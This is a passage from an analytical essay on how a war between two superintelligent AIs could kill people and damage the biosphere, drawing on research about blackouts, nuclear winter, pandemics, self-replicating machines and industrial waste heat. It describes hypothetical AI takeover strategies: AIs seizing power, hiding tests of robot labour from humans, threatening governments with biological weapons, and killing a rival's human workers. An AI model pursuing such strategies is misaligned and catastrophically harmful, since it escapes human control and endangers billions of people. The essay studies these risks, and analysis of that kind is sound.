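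The highest of these estimates is about one resident in a thousand. At that rate, a worldwide blackout would kill about eight million people, but Puerto Rico is a poor guide to such a large disaster. Its toll includes deaths from the storm itself, but it was also limited by generators and medical supplies from the US mainland and by many residents being able to leave. If every country lost power, people would have no outside help and nowhere better to go.

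### Food after a worldwide blackout

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much farmers could grow if a catastrophe cut off electricity and stopped industry worldwide. Coordinated cyberattacks on power grids are one possible cause, so a fight that began in software could lead to this outcome.

They fitted a statistical model to yields of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, using differences in climate, soil, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. Then they reduced the industrial inputs and calculated what each area would produce. In their scenario, farmers spend the first year with no electric irrigation pumps and only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but they still have fuel for their machines. From the second year, they have none of these inputs and rely on cattle for manure and to pull ploughs.

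| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Crop yield losses could reach 75 percent in heavily industrialised farming regions such as Central Europe. In Africa, where many farms use little fertiliser or machinery, the average loss is about 26 percent. An earlier estimate, based on preindustrial yields, was a 60 percent loss worldwide.

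Mass starvation in the first year would come mainly from a failure to move food to the people who needed it, rather than from smaller harvests. The world usually has four to seven months of food in reserve, which could roughly cover the first year's losses. People also eat only a little over half of the world's crop calories directly, and most of the rest goes to livestock and fuel. If people slaughtered most of their animals and ate those crops themselves, the smaller harvests might still feed most of humanity.

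*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* assumes that some food distribution continues, even though long-distance trade largely stops. That may be too optimistic. The world's diesel stocks would run its farm machinery for a little over a year, but most lorries and freight trains also burn diesel, so every food delivery would leave less diesel for tractors. In a war, the AIs might take the fuel for their own machines, or destroy railways and ports to cut off each other's supplies. Shops in large cities usually hold only a few days' food, so millions of people could starve while grain sat in silos elsewhere.

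The estimate also leaves out shortages of seed and tools, people fleeing their homes, and farmers' lack of experience with older methods, most of which would make harvests worse. Corn is especially vulnerable to seed shortages because most of it grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy from specialised companies. Repairing part of the grid would help, but large transformers take 12 to 24 months to make even when industry works normally.

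Factories can make some food without crops, for example by feeding natural gas to edible microbes. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that feeding one person this way would take about 6 percent of the electricity the United States produces per person. Feeding eight billion people would take roughly a fifth of all the electricity the world generates. Survivors of a worldwide blackout would not have that much, and an AI that still had it would be reluctant to give it up during a war.

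Loss of infrastructure could kill billions of people, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone. Nearly a billion people were alive in 1800, before power grids existed. Today about 700 million people live without electricity, and many of them grow much of their own food. Human extinction would require something that also reached these communities, such as weapons that kill people directly or a ruined climate. ALLFED's *food trade disruption after global catastrophes* finds, for instance, that an abrupt loss of sunlight would probably disrupt the food trade more than a loss of infrastructure would.

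Most other species would suffer less than people. Survivors would hunt more animals and cut more trees for fuel, and abandoned chemical plants would poison some rivers. But industrial fishing would stop for lack of fuel. Much of the biosphere could survive a collapse that killed most humans.

### How long the AIs would need people

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself. Humans run and repair the power stations. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few companies, whose engineers have skills that other firms find hard to copy.

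A capable AI might work out how to do all this with robots, but it couldn't be confident until it had tried. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed humans before trying would be risking its future on untested skills, and that humans would probably notice the tests. The AI could instead persuade or force people to work for it, but it would need the cooperation of specialists all over the world.

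One reader objected that AI Impacts had overlooked obvious ways to reduce these problems. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

How soon the loss of human workers would harm an AI at war depends on which workers it loses. It might lose electricity within days without the people who run power stations. Losing chipmakers would harm it more slowly, because if its processors lasted six years on average, only about 1.4 percent would fail each month. In the earlier example, even closely matched AIs finished their heavy fighting within a month, so a combatant could wreck the world's chip industry and win the war long before it ran short of processors.

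An AI's need for workers mainly protects the people on its own side. If two AIs use the same power grid, both have a reason to keep its operators alive. If they use different grids, each can weaken the other by deliberately killing the other's operators. Neither AI needs all eight billion people. Each could protect the workers it relied on, along with those who fed and cared for them, and let everyone else starve.

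This restraint ends once an AI has shown that its robots can run its power stations and build new chips, robots and factories without human help. It could end sooner if the AI had enough spare processors to last until it learned the remaining skills. Two AIs that had already taken power from humans would not need to hide their tests.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a possible future in which machines no longer depend on people. Robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, so countries trade less and prepare more for war. Each country guards its borders with huge fleets of drones programmed to attack if anyone crosses a red line. One violation triggers a counterattack that crosses another red line, and leaders who try to stop the fighting look weak. The drones keep fighting until the war has killed almost everyone.

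The story illustrates how a war could outlast the societies that started it, but it isn't evidence that one would. Its combatants are states with automated armies. A superintelligence would presumably be better at foreseeing such a spiral, though it might already have committed itself to retaliate. Critch and Tsimerman class the deaths as intentional because the states meant to kill at least some people. If two indifferent AIs fought the same war over mines and power stations, the deaths would be collateral. The story also doesn't explain how a war between drone fleets would kill people who live far from anything worth fighting over.

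## What nuclear, biological and self-replicating weapons would do to bystanders

Some weapons could kill people far from anything the AIs were fighting over. Smoke from cities set on fire by nuclear weapons could ruin harvests on every continent, and infected travellers could carry a pathogen around the world. Self-replicating machines could spread wherever there was material and energy for them to use.

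### Why an AI would use nuclear weapons

Burning cities is a poor way to destroy an AI that keeps copies of itself in many countries, and it would harm the people in those cities far more than the AI.

But an AI also needs electricity and new machines, and nuclear weapons could destroy its power stations, chip plants and ports, many of which are in or near cities. An AI that hoped to capture a factory would not bomb it, but one that was losing the war might prefer to see it destroyed.

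Human governments have an extra reason for restraint. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes what scientists call self-assured destruction, in which even a successful first strike cools the climate so much that the attacker's own people may starve. An AI doesn't eat, so this would deter it only if it needed human workers or sunlight. In the largest war recently modelled by climate scientists, soot blocks about three-quarters of the sunlight over farmland. An AI that ran on solar panels would lose most of its power, but one with nuclear reactors or solar collectors in orbit would lose very little.

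### Famine after a nuclear war

In 2022, a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University estimated how many people would starve after nuclear wars of different sizes, each lasting one week. The team put the soot from burning cities into a climate model, then used the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight to calculate how much food farmers and fishing fleets would produce. From this, they estimated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year, when stored food had run out.

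| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The three wars with 250 weapons use progressively more powerful weapons. The first five scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan, and in the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia. In every scenario, famine threatens 9 to 18 times as many people as the explosions kill.

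In the largest war, farmland cools by up to 15°C. By comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler on average during the last ice age than it is today. Crop production falls by around 90 percent in the third and fourth years, and most countries can feed less than a quarter of their people, though Australia and New Zealand do better than most. Of the 6.7 billion people in the model, which uses the 2010 population, about 1.4 billion would still have food. That is a catastrophe but not extinction, though the survivors would face several more years of cold.

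These figures are for a world where countries stop trading food and people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still grow enough for everyone if people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared the food equally worldwide. Most deaths in the smaller wars would therefore happen because people didn't share food. Sharing would be much harder if the AIs had also wrecked ports and power grids. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause food, water and power systems to fail far from the explosions.

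The Rutgers-led estimates leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse. They also leave out hardier crops and foods made without sunlight, which would help if people could produce them in time.

### The dispute over soot

All these famine estimates depend on smoke reaching the stratosphere. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere is above the weather, so soot can stay there for years, and sunlight heats it and lifts it higher. Ross reports that scientists largely agree that a lot of soot at that height would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

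*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two teams' studies of a regional war. A team from Rutgers and two other American research centres found that it would cause a global nuclear winter, while a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, found much smaller effects. The teams made different assumptions about the kind of fire an explosion would start in a crowded city and the soot it would produce.

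The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, and stopped too soon. It also left out the heat that clouds release as they form, which helps smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered the objection about fuel with new simulations that used a range of fuel loads. It said the simulated winds were too light to prevent a firestorm, but agreed that cloud heat needed more work.

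Forest fires provide evidence for part of the nuclear winter theory. Smoke from huge fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, rose further as the sun heated it, and stayed there for months. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war in the table would produce 250 times as much.

Ross points out that the two sides also have different interests. Many of the university scientists think their findings weaken the case for a nuclear first strike, while the weapons laboratories benefit from spending on nuclear arms. These interests are a reason to test both models independently, but they don't show which is right.

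The latest official American assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that how the fires would behave is one of the largest uncertainties, because researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain or how rubble burns. The committee thought a country was more likely to use about half of its weapons than all of them. The largest war it proposed for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the largest war in the table.

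A United Nations panel is reviewing the same evidence and is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the work as still under way in November 2026.

A nuclear war between AIs might produce less soot than one between humans. A data centre or power station in open country contains much less to burn than a city does, and a superintelligence might need fewer weapons by choosing its targets better. But oil refineries and ports burn well, and an AI indifferent to humans would not avoid a city to prevent a famine. Even if little soot reached the stratosphere, the explosions, fallout and loss of infrastructure could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

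### What a nuclear war would do to other species

The National Academies' committee expected darkness and cold to slow plant growth, especially in northern forests. In the worst cases, ocean life would lose up to half the light it needs for photosynthesis, and changes in ocean chemistry would threaten coral reefs. Some species would probably die out locally, while others would move onto abandoned farmland. Hungry people might clear more tropical forest to grow food.

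Soot and gases from nuclear explosions would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports new simulations suggesting that this smaller war could damage the layer as much as one between the United States and Russia.

Nobody has confidently estimated how many species a nuclear war would drive extinct. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which outlines a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, compares nuclear war to the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. The impact had physically similar but more extreme effects, and about 75 percent of known species died out. Life recovered over millions of years. Toon's comparison suggests that a nuclear war could cause a mass extinction but would not end the biosphere.

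### Why machines would use a weapon that only harms people

Pathogens can't infect computers, so an AI would use biological weapons against another AI only indirectly, perhaps to kill the people who run its rival's power stations or the soldiers and officials who protect them. Those deaths would be deliberate, but if the disease then spread to people uninvolved in the war, their deaths would be collateral.

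A biological weapon would be most useful to an AI that no longer needed people, if it was fighting one that still did. An AI that depended on human workers would put them at risk by using the weapon, unless it could protect them. Killing people would achieve almost nothing against a rival with robots for every job. An epidemic might also spread too slowly to affect the heavy fighting, because it takes weeks or months to spread, and in the earlier example even closely matched AIs finished their heavy fighting within a month.

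An AI could get what it wants faster by threatening to release a biological weapon than by releasing one. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told Patel that an AI able to kill most humans with such a weapon would be "playing at the level of the superpowers". Governments might then hesitate to destroy its data centres, even after they knew it was misbehaving. Shulman was describing a conflict with humans, but an AI could use the same threat to make a government stop helping a rival AI.

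Threats are dangerous because they can fail. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, withholds the vaccine as leverage, and does not reach a deal before most of humanity dies.

Fear of retaliation might restrain the AIs. Shulman compared rival AIs to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights one neighbour may be hurt, while the others benefit without taking any risk. But he thought mutual destruction would deter AIs less than it deters people, because an AI may not mind losing most of its copies as long as a few survive with enough equipment to rebuild its industry. An AI with such equipment, which Shulman called a seed, could accept the destruction of almost everything else, including all humans.

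He added that a seed would have to be either very large or far more advanced than today's factories. The AIs probably wouldn't have one early in a conflict. Later, two AIs with hidden seeds might each try to destroy whatever the other could use to recover. That would put people in great danger, even though neither AI would gain anything from their deaths.

### How far a disease could spread

Past epidemics give only a rough idea of the possible death toll. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, less than 3 percent of the world's population. Diseases can kill a far larger share of an animal population. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. The rabbit population fell from about 600 million to 100 million in two years. It then partly recovered as the rabbits became more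 resistant and milder strains spread.

A superintelligence might be able to make a disease worse than any natural one, but nobody has good evidence about how much worse. A disease that killed most of humanity but missed people on remote islands and in sealed shelters is easier to imagine than one that killed everyone.

A disease that affected only humans would spare most other species, but wildlife diseases can be much more destructive. A fungus that people have spread around the world has contributed to the decline of about 500 amphibian species, around 90 of which are probably extinct.

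### The warning about mirror bacteria

*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* by 38 scientists in December 2024, warned that mirror bacteria could threaten both people and wildlife. These bacteria would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, which differ from the natural ones as a left hand differs from a right. No such bacterium exists, and the scientists urged that nobody create one.

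A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a 2024 paper in Science, argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The paper could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species. If it became established in soil and water, people might never be able to remove it.

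Other researchers have since questioned whether a mirror bacterium would do well in the wild, where much of the food would have the wrong form for it. Some also worry that broad restrictions would hold back research on mirror-image medicines, which are not alive and can't reproduce. Whether the bacterium would do well in the wild is hard to settle because the most direct test would be to create it. The scientists who issued the warning did not want to wait for proof because they thought the harm might be irreversible.

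Even if the warning is right, an AI at war would have little reason to use such a weapon, because the weapon would not damage a rival's machines and the AI could not call it back. The danger would come mainly from a threat that failed, or from an AI that no longer needed any living thing and was fighting one that still relied on human workers.

### Machines that consume the biosphere

Self-replicating machines could give an AI a more direct reason to destroy living things. Writers on nanotechnology have long imagined microscopic robots that take plants and animals apart and build copies of themselves from the carbon, a scenario they call grey goo. An AI with such robots could destroy a forest as a side effect of the war, by turning it into more machines before its rival did.

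Nobody has built such a robot, and some researchers doubt that anyone could. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumed it was possible and asked how fast the robots could consume the biosphere. He estimated that living things on land contain about 100 million joules per square metre, while a day's sunshine delivers at most 10 million. This matches the ratio Soares recalled.

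Waste heat would limit how fast self-replicating robots could consume the biosphere. Without that limit, the descendants of a single robot could consume all of it in about two hours if their numbers doubled every 100 seconds or so. But the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so robots that worked too fast would boil or burn the material they needed.

A hotter planet radiates more. In Freitas's model, the Earth at a temperature of T kelvin radiates 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 watts, of which 1.75 × 10^17 watts only balances the incoming sunlight. If the robots release E joules during their last doubling, that doubling must take at least this many seconds:

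t = E / (2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17)

Freitas estimated the mass of living things at 5 × 10^15 kilograms. If the robots give off 100 million joules for each kilogram, the total energy, E, is about 5 × 10^23 joules. At an average surface temperature of 300 kelvin (27°C), the last doubling then takes about four months.

| Heat released per kilogram | Last doubling if the Earth warms by 4°C | If it warms by 19°C | If it warms to boiling point |
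|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas considered 100 MJ the most likely figure, and estimated that robots that warmed the Earth by only 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. With 19°C of warming, they would need about seven months, including the earlier doublings that heat would slow down. Long before they finished, that much warming would ruin harvests and kill many people the robots had not yet reached.

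The robots would also have to consume living matter faster than it regrows. Freitas estimated that plants and other organisms could replace between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year, so robots that consumed less than that might never destroy the biosphere.

### What critics question in Freitas's analysis

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised Freitas's calculations but thought his conclusion was too comforting. Freitas chose 4°C of warming because it was close to the smallest amount that climate scientists would quickly notice. Finney replied that robots eating the biosphere could not stay hidden for 20 months, so they would gain nothing by working that slowly.

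Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Freitas himself estimated that plants release only 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they turn into living matter, so he was assuming that advanced robots would be less efficient than plants. At 10 MJ, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. Freitas accepted that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, but knew of no design that could achieve it.

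The heat limit doesn't apply to every kind of replicator either. Freitas also considered airborne machines that run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. They would add little heat, but they could starve plants by blocking the light. He estimated that shading the whole planet would take only about 0.2 percent of the carbon in the atmosphere.

Freitas expected vigilant authorities to detect the robots early and destroy them with defensive machines. *Freitas on Gray Goo* points out that his defence, which would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, needs far better technology than the attackers have. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* later said that effective defences were feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

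In a war between AIs, the only defender strong enough to stop one side's self-replicating robots might be the rival AI. It would have a good reason to act, because every forest the robots consumed would make its enemy stronger. But it would be protecting its own position rather than the forest, so it might burn the forest before the robots reached it or release self-replicating robots of its own.

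### How the weapons compare

| | Nuclear | Biological | Self-replicating machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human deaths | Hundreds of millions from explosions, and perhaps more than 5 billion from famine | Anywhere from very few to most of humanity | Everyone, if nothing stopped the machines |
| Harm to other life | Years of cold and darkness, with many possible extinctions | Small for a human disease, possibly severe for mirror bacteria | Nearly total, if nothing stopped the machines |
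| Harm after fighting stops | Cooling for more than ten years | Until the disease runs out of people to infect or someone controls it, and perhaps permanently for mirror bacteria | Until their owner or an enemy stops them |

Nuclear weapons are the most likely of these weapons to help one AI defeat another, because they destroy machines as well as people. Scientists also understand their effects best, and even the largest war in the Rutgers-led study leaves more than a billion people with food. A mirror bacterium might leave fewer survivors but would not harm a rival's machines. Replicators that could consume the whole biosphere may be impossible to build. Several lesser disasters at once could also cause extinction, but none of these estimates covers such a combination. For example, a pandemic and failed power grids could strike people who were already starving in a nuclear winter.

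## How far a wartime industrial race would damage the biosphere

Two AIs at war could kill people without attacking them, by taking over farmland or by heating the planet with their factories. An AI that slowed its industrial growth to prevent this would fall behind its rival. The damage would therefore depend mainly on how fast the AIs' industry could grow and where its energy came from.

### How people could starve without anyone intending it

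Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which this happens in peacetime. Robots take over almost all paid work and become the main customers as well as producers. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops. Food runs short, and people without wages can't outbid machines for the land. Factories also release pollution that poisons humans but doesn't harm machines. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining humans have starved.

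Most people in the story die because there is nothing to eat. Nobody wants a famine, but one results because each field goes to whoever can make the most money from it. The machines also deliberately kill some violent protesters as pests.

By a rough calculation, a farmer would do badly in that competition. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, designs a solar panel for a fast-growing economy, a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and staple down. It lasts only a year, and in a sunny place it would supply about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. While a hectare of wheat feeds roughly a dozen people, a hectare of this film would supply 400 kilowatts, enough to run about 400 humanoid robots.

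In a war, an AI wouldn't need to buy the field. It might still prefer deserts, which are sunnier and have fewer people to get in the way, but building far from its factories would slow it down. Binder estimates that a solar power system with overnight storage takes about four days to produce the energy needed to build it if the factories are next door, ten days if they are 1,000 kilometres away, and 28 days if they are 3,000 kilometres away. The increase comes mostly from the extra power lines, which are also easy targets. Many of the world's factories stand near farmland, so an AI that wanted more electricity within weeks would have a reason to take the nearest fields.

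Covering all the land on Earth with Binder's panels would supply about 6 × 10^15 watts, some 300 times the energy people use today. Cropland makes up about a ninth of that land. If a solar-powered industry started at today's energy use, it would need an area as large as all the world's cropland after about five doublings, and all the land on Earth after about eight.

### Mining, water and waste

If the AIs stopped at 10^15 watts, about 50 times today's energy use, the panels and power lines would need 884 million tonnes of copper by Binder's figures. That is nearly all the known reserves. Miners dig up roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so they would have to move about 177 billion tonnes, considerably more than all the materials people now take from the Earth in a year. Much copper ore contains sulphur, and crushed ore left in the rain produces sulphuric acid, which can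 kill fish in nearby rivers for decades.

The panels would also contain about 2.4 grams of lead per square metre. If one layer of panels crumbled into the topsoil, it would add about as much lead as soil naturally contains. An AI would have a reason to recycle its panels, since lead would be scarce too, but it might abandon them on land it had lost to its rival.

Fresh water could run short even sooner. Cooling machines by evaporating water takes little equipment, but removing 10^15 watts of heat this way would use about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, more than three times what people now take from rivers, lakes and wells. The AIs could use seawater or blow air over radiators instead, but both methods need more equipment, so an AI trying to expand quickly might drain nearby rivers first.

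### How fast AI-run industry could grow

Human labour has always limited industrial growth, because a new factory is useless without people to staff it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that if AIs and robots removed that limit and industry reinvested everything it made, output would double about once a year with no new technology. The calculation uses US government records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) notes that other estimates that assume full automation give similar results, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

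| What is growing | Doubling time in Binder's estimates |
|---|---|
| Fully automated industry with today's methods | About 1 year |
| The same industry if it reinvests only half its output | 20 months |
| Energy supply alone, with thin, short-lived solar panels | 10 days to a month |

Industry that doubled every 30 days, as in the earlier example of two racing AIs, would therefore need better technology than we have. Binder's fastest figures also cover only energy, and he thinks the need for robots and computer chips could slow growth in the rest of the economy.

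War could also slow industrial growth. An AI that spent half its output on missiles would have only half left for new factories, and its rival would destroy some of those. A long arms race with little fighting might be worse for the biosphere, because both AIs would keep building and lose few factories. A commenter on Binder's work wrote that "there's no limit to how expensive or destructive an arms race can get".

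Growth would start slowly in any case, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Binder therefore expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, suggests that AIs could begin by designing equipment and managing the humans who build it.

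*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly human factories have expanded in emergencies. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. A similar push today might let makers of industrial robot arms double their output every 10 to 16 months, instead of every eight years. But a new factory takes at least six months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, and the world makes only enough precision gears for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their figures are a better guide to the first year or two than to later years.

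*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that some essential physical jobs might remain very hard to automate. Growth would then stall when the economy ran out of people to do them. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That growth, just over four doublings, is too little for waste heat to matter much, but a solar-powered industry of that size would cover an area more than half as large as the world's cropland.

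In the discussion under Part 1, one reader thought computer chip production might also hold back growth, if not at the first doubling then by the fourth. Binder doubted this, because chips make up a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, but said he hadn't looked at them in detail. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected more generally that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

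This objection matters less for a war between superintelligences. Binder's calculation leaves out new inventions, which two superintelligences would surely make. Laws or public opposition could hardly restrain AIs that had already taken power. Once robots can do every job, a doubling time of about a year seems a reasonable guess. A month is possible but much more speculative.

### Coal and gas

An AI with today's technology would have a strong reason to burn fossil fuels. In Part 4, Binder calculates growth rates for an automated economy that runs its factories almost nonstop and drops equipment that exists only for human workers. That economy could double in about seven months with fossil fuels, compared with about 17 months with today's solar panels.

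If two equal AIs begin a race and only one burns coal and gas, after 17 months that AI will have about 2.6 times as much industry as its solar-powered rival. Under the fourth-power rule from the earlier example, the rival could then expect to win only about 2 percent of the prize. Binder's thin panels would remove this incentive to burn fossil fuels, since they would let a solar-powered economy grow faster than a fossil-fuelled one does now.

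Human companies in a hurry already make similar choices. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* that Meta is building a data centre in Louisiana that will use 2.3 gigawatts, twice as much as New Orleans uses on its hottest days. The local utility is building three gas plants to supply it. Binder's panels could also power the data centre, but they would cover an area about the size of Manhattan.

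Known reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon. If our economy doubled every year and still relied on these fuels as much as it does now, it would burn them all in about six years. The carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by roughly another 1.7°C. Harder-to-reach deposits contain at least seven times as much carbon.

### How much heat the Earth can take

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, whatever the source. Factories therefore face the same heat limit as Freitas's self-replicating robots. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

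ΔT = T × ((1 + H / A)^(1/4) − 1)

The Earth's average surface temperature (T) is 288 kelvin (15°C), and the planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight (A). Human industry now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the resulting waste heat (H) warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree.

| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today's | Doublings from today | Eventual warming |
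|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 times | 6 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 600 times | 9 | 7°C |
| 18% | 1,100 times | 10 | 12°C |
| 72% | 4,300 times | 12 | 42°C |

Using 255 kelvin, the colder temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, gives slightly less warming, about 0.6°C for 1 percent and 6°C for 10 percent. Both calculations leave out feedbacks such as melting ice, which would probably make the warming worse.

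Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse, as the loss of some species starves others. At 12°C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. At around 42°C, so much water vapour might reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its water to space.

An industry that doubled every month would reach the 10 percent level in about nine months, while one that doubled every year would take about nine years. In either case, it would take only three doublings to go from a level that would melt some ice to one that could trigger a mass extinction.

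The warming would come later, because the oceans take years to heat up. At the 10 percent level, the top 75 metres of the sea would warm by about 3°C in the first year. If the AIs doubled their industry every month and one of them won within a year, most of the warming would not yet have happened. The winner could prevent the worst of the warming by shutting down enough industry. If it kept building, the deaths that followed would come mainly from its peacetime expansion.

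### Why solar panels add less heat

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes solar power as thermodynamically safe because it only redirects energy that already reaches the Earth, whereas coal and nuclear power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. This is nearly right, but solar panels are usually darker than the ground beneath them, so they also absorb some light that would otherwise have been reflected into space.

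Farmland reflects about a fifth of the sunlight that falls on it. A solar panel there that reflects 5 percent and turns a quarter of the light into electricity would add about 0.6 joules of heat per joule of electricity. On pale desert sand, it could add more than one joule. Nuclear plants add about three joules, because they turn only around a third of their heat into electricity, and fusion plants that boiled water to drive turbines would be similar. Power beamed down from satellites would add at least one joule, since none of that energy would otherwise reach the ground.

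Covering all the land on Earth with solar panels would warm the planet by only about 3°C, but the panels would destroy forests and farms by blocking their light long before the heat became deadly. Fusion plants supplying the same electricity would warm the planet by about 10°C but take up far less land, so forests could survive until it became too hot for them.

### Whether the oceans would boil

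Greenblatt and Levin both mention boiling oceans when they discuss unrestrained AI industry. Boiling the oceans would take far more energy than making the Earth unlivable would. Heating all the seawater to 100°C would take about 5 × 10^26 joules, and turning it into steam would bring the total to about 3.6 × 10^27, roughly the energy in all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 650 years.

The AIs would need an energy source about 650 times as powerful as the sunlight reaching Earth to boil the oceans in a year. They could use a huge swarm of solar collectors in space, since the Sun gives off all the energy needed to boil the oceans in less than ten seconds. In principle, they could also fuse about 0.02 percent of the deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the sea. Their energy use would have to double about 22 times from today's level. Waste heat would make much of the Earth unlivable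 for mammals after ten doublings, so any people who lived to see the oceans boil would have been in shelters for a long time.

Some life would survive even 42°C of warming, because there are microbes that thrive in water hotter than 100°C and others that live deep underground. An industrial race could destroy forests, fish and nearly all animals while leaving bacteria alive.

### When a combatant would build in space

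Waste heat is a reason to move industry off the Earth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as the Earth does. Computers could run there and send their results back.

But the reason is much weaker for an AI that doesn't care about life on Earth. Computer chips already run at temperatures that would kill a person, so a planet 12°C warmer would only make them somewhat harder to cool. Such an AI might therefore keep building on the ground long after the animals had died.

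Launching also takes energy. Suppose a computer in orbit, with its solar panels and radiators, weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt it uses, which would be very light by today's standards. A large rocket burns about 500 million joules of fuel per kilogram it puts into orbit, so the panels would need about two months to collect as much energy as the launch used. In that time, an AI whose industry doubled every month could have quadrupled whatever it built on the ground instead. If its industry doubled only once a year, the delay would be a much smaller setback.

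Zhu and Zhu point out that a rocket launch heats the Earth, so a data centre in orbit helps only if it runs long enough to keep more heat away than its launch released. In this example, that would also take about two months. The data centre might not survive that long in a war, because satellites are fragile and a rival can easily predict where they will be.

War could nevertheless make the AIs start building in space sooner. Forethought lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the dangers of rapid AI progress, and a rival that settled the Moon or Mercury first could soon have more energy than Earth could supply. If an outpost started with a thousandth of the industry an AI had on Earth, it would need only ten doublings to reach that original amount. A defeated AI could also rebuild from a hidden outpost. Both AIs might therefore launch small factories early, while keeping most of their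 industry on Earth, where it would help them sooner.

Each AI would also try to stop the other from moving its industry into space. Rockets are visible from far away, and launch sites are hard to hide. If each AI could shoot down the other's rockets but neither could win on the ground, their industries would stay on Earth and keep growing there. If they doubled every year, they would reach the 10 percent level in about nine years, even if neither AI fired again at anything on the ground.

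## Whether a short war or a quick settlement would spare life on Earth

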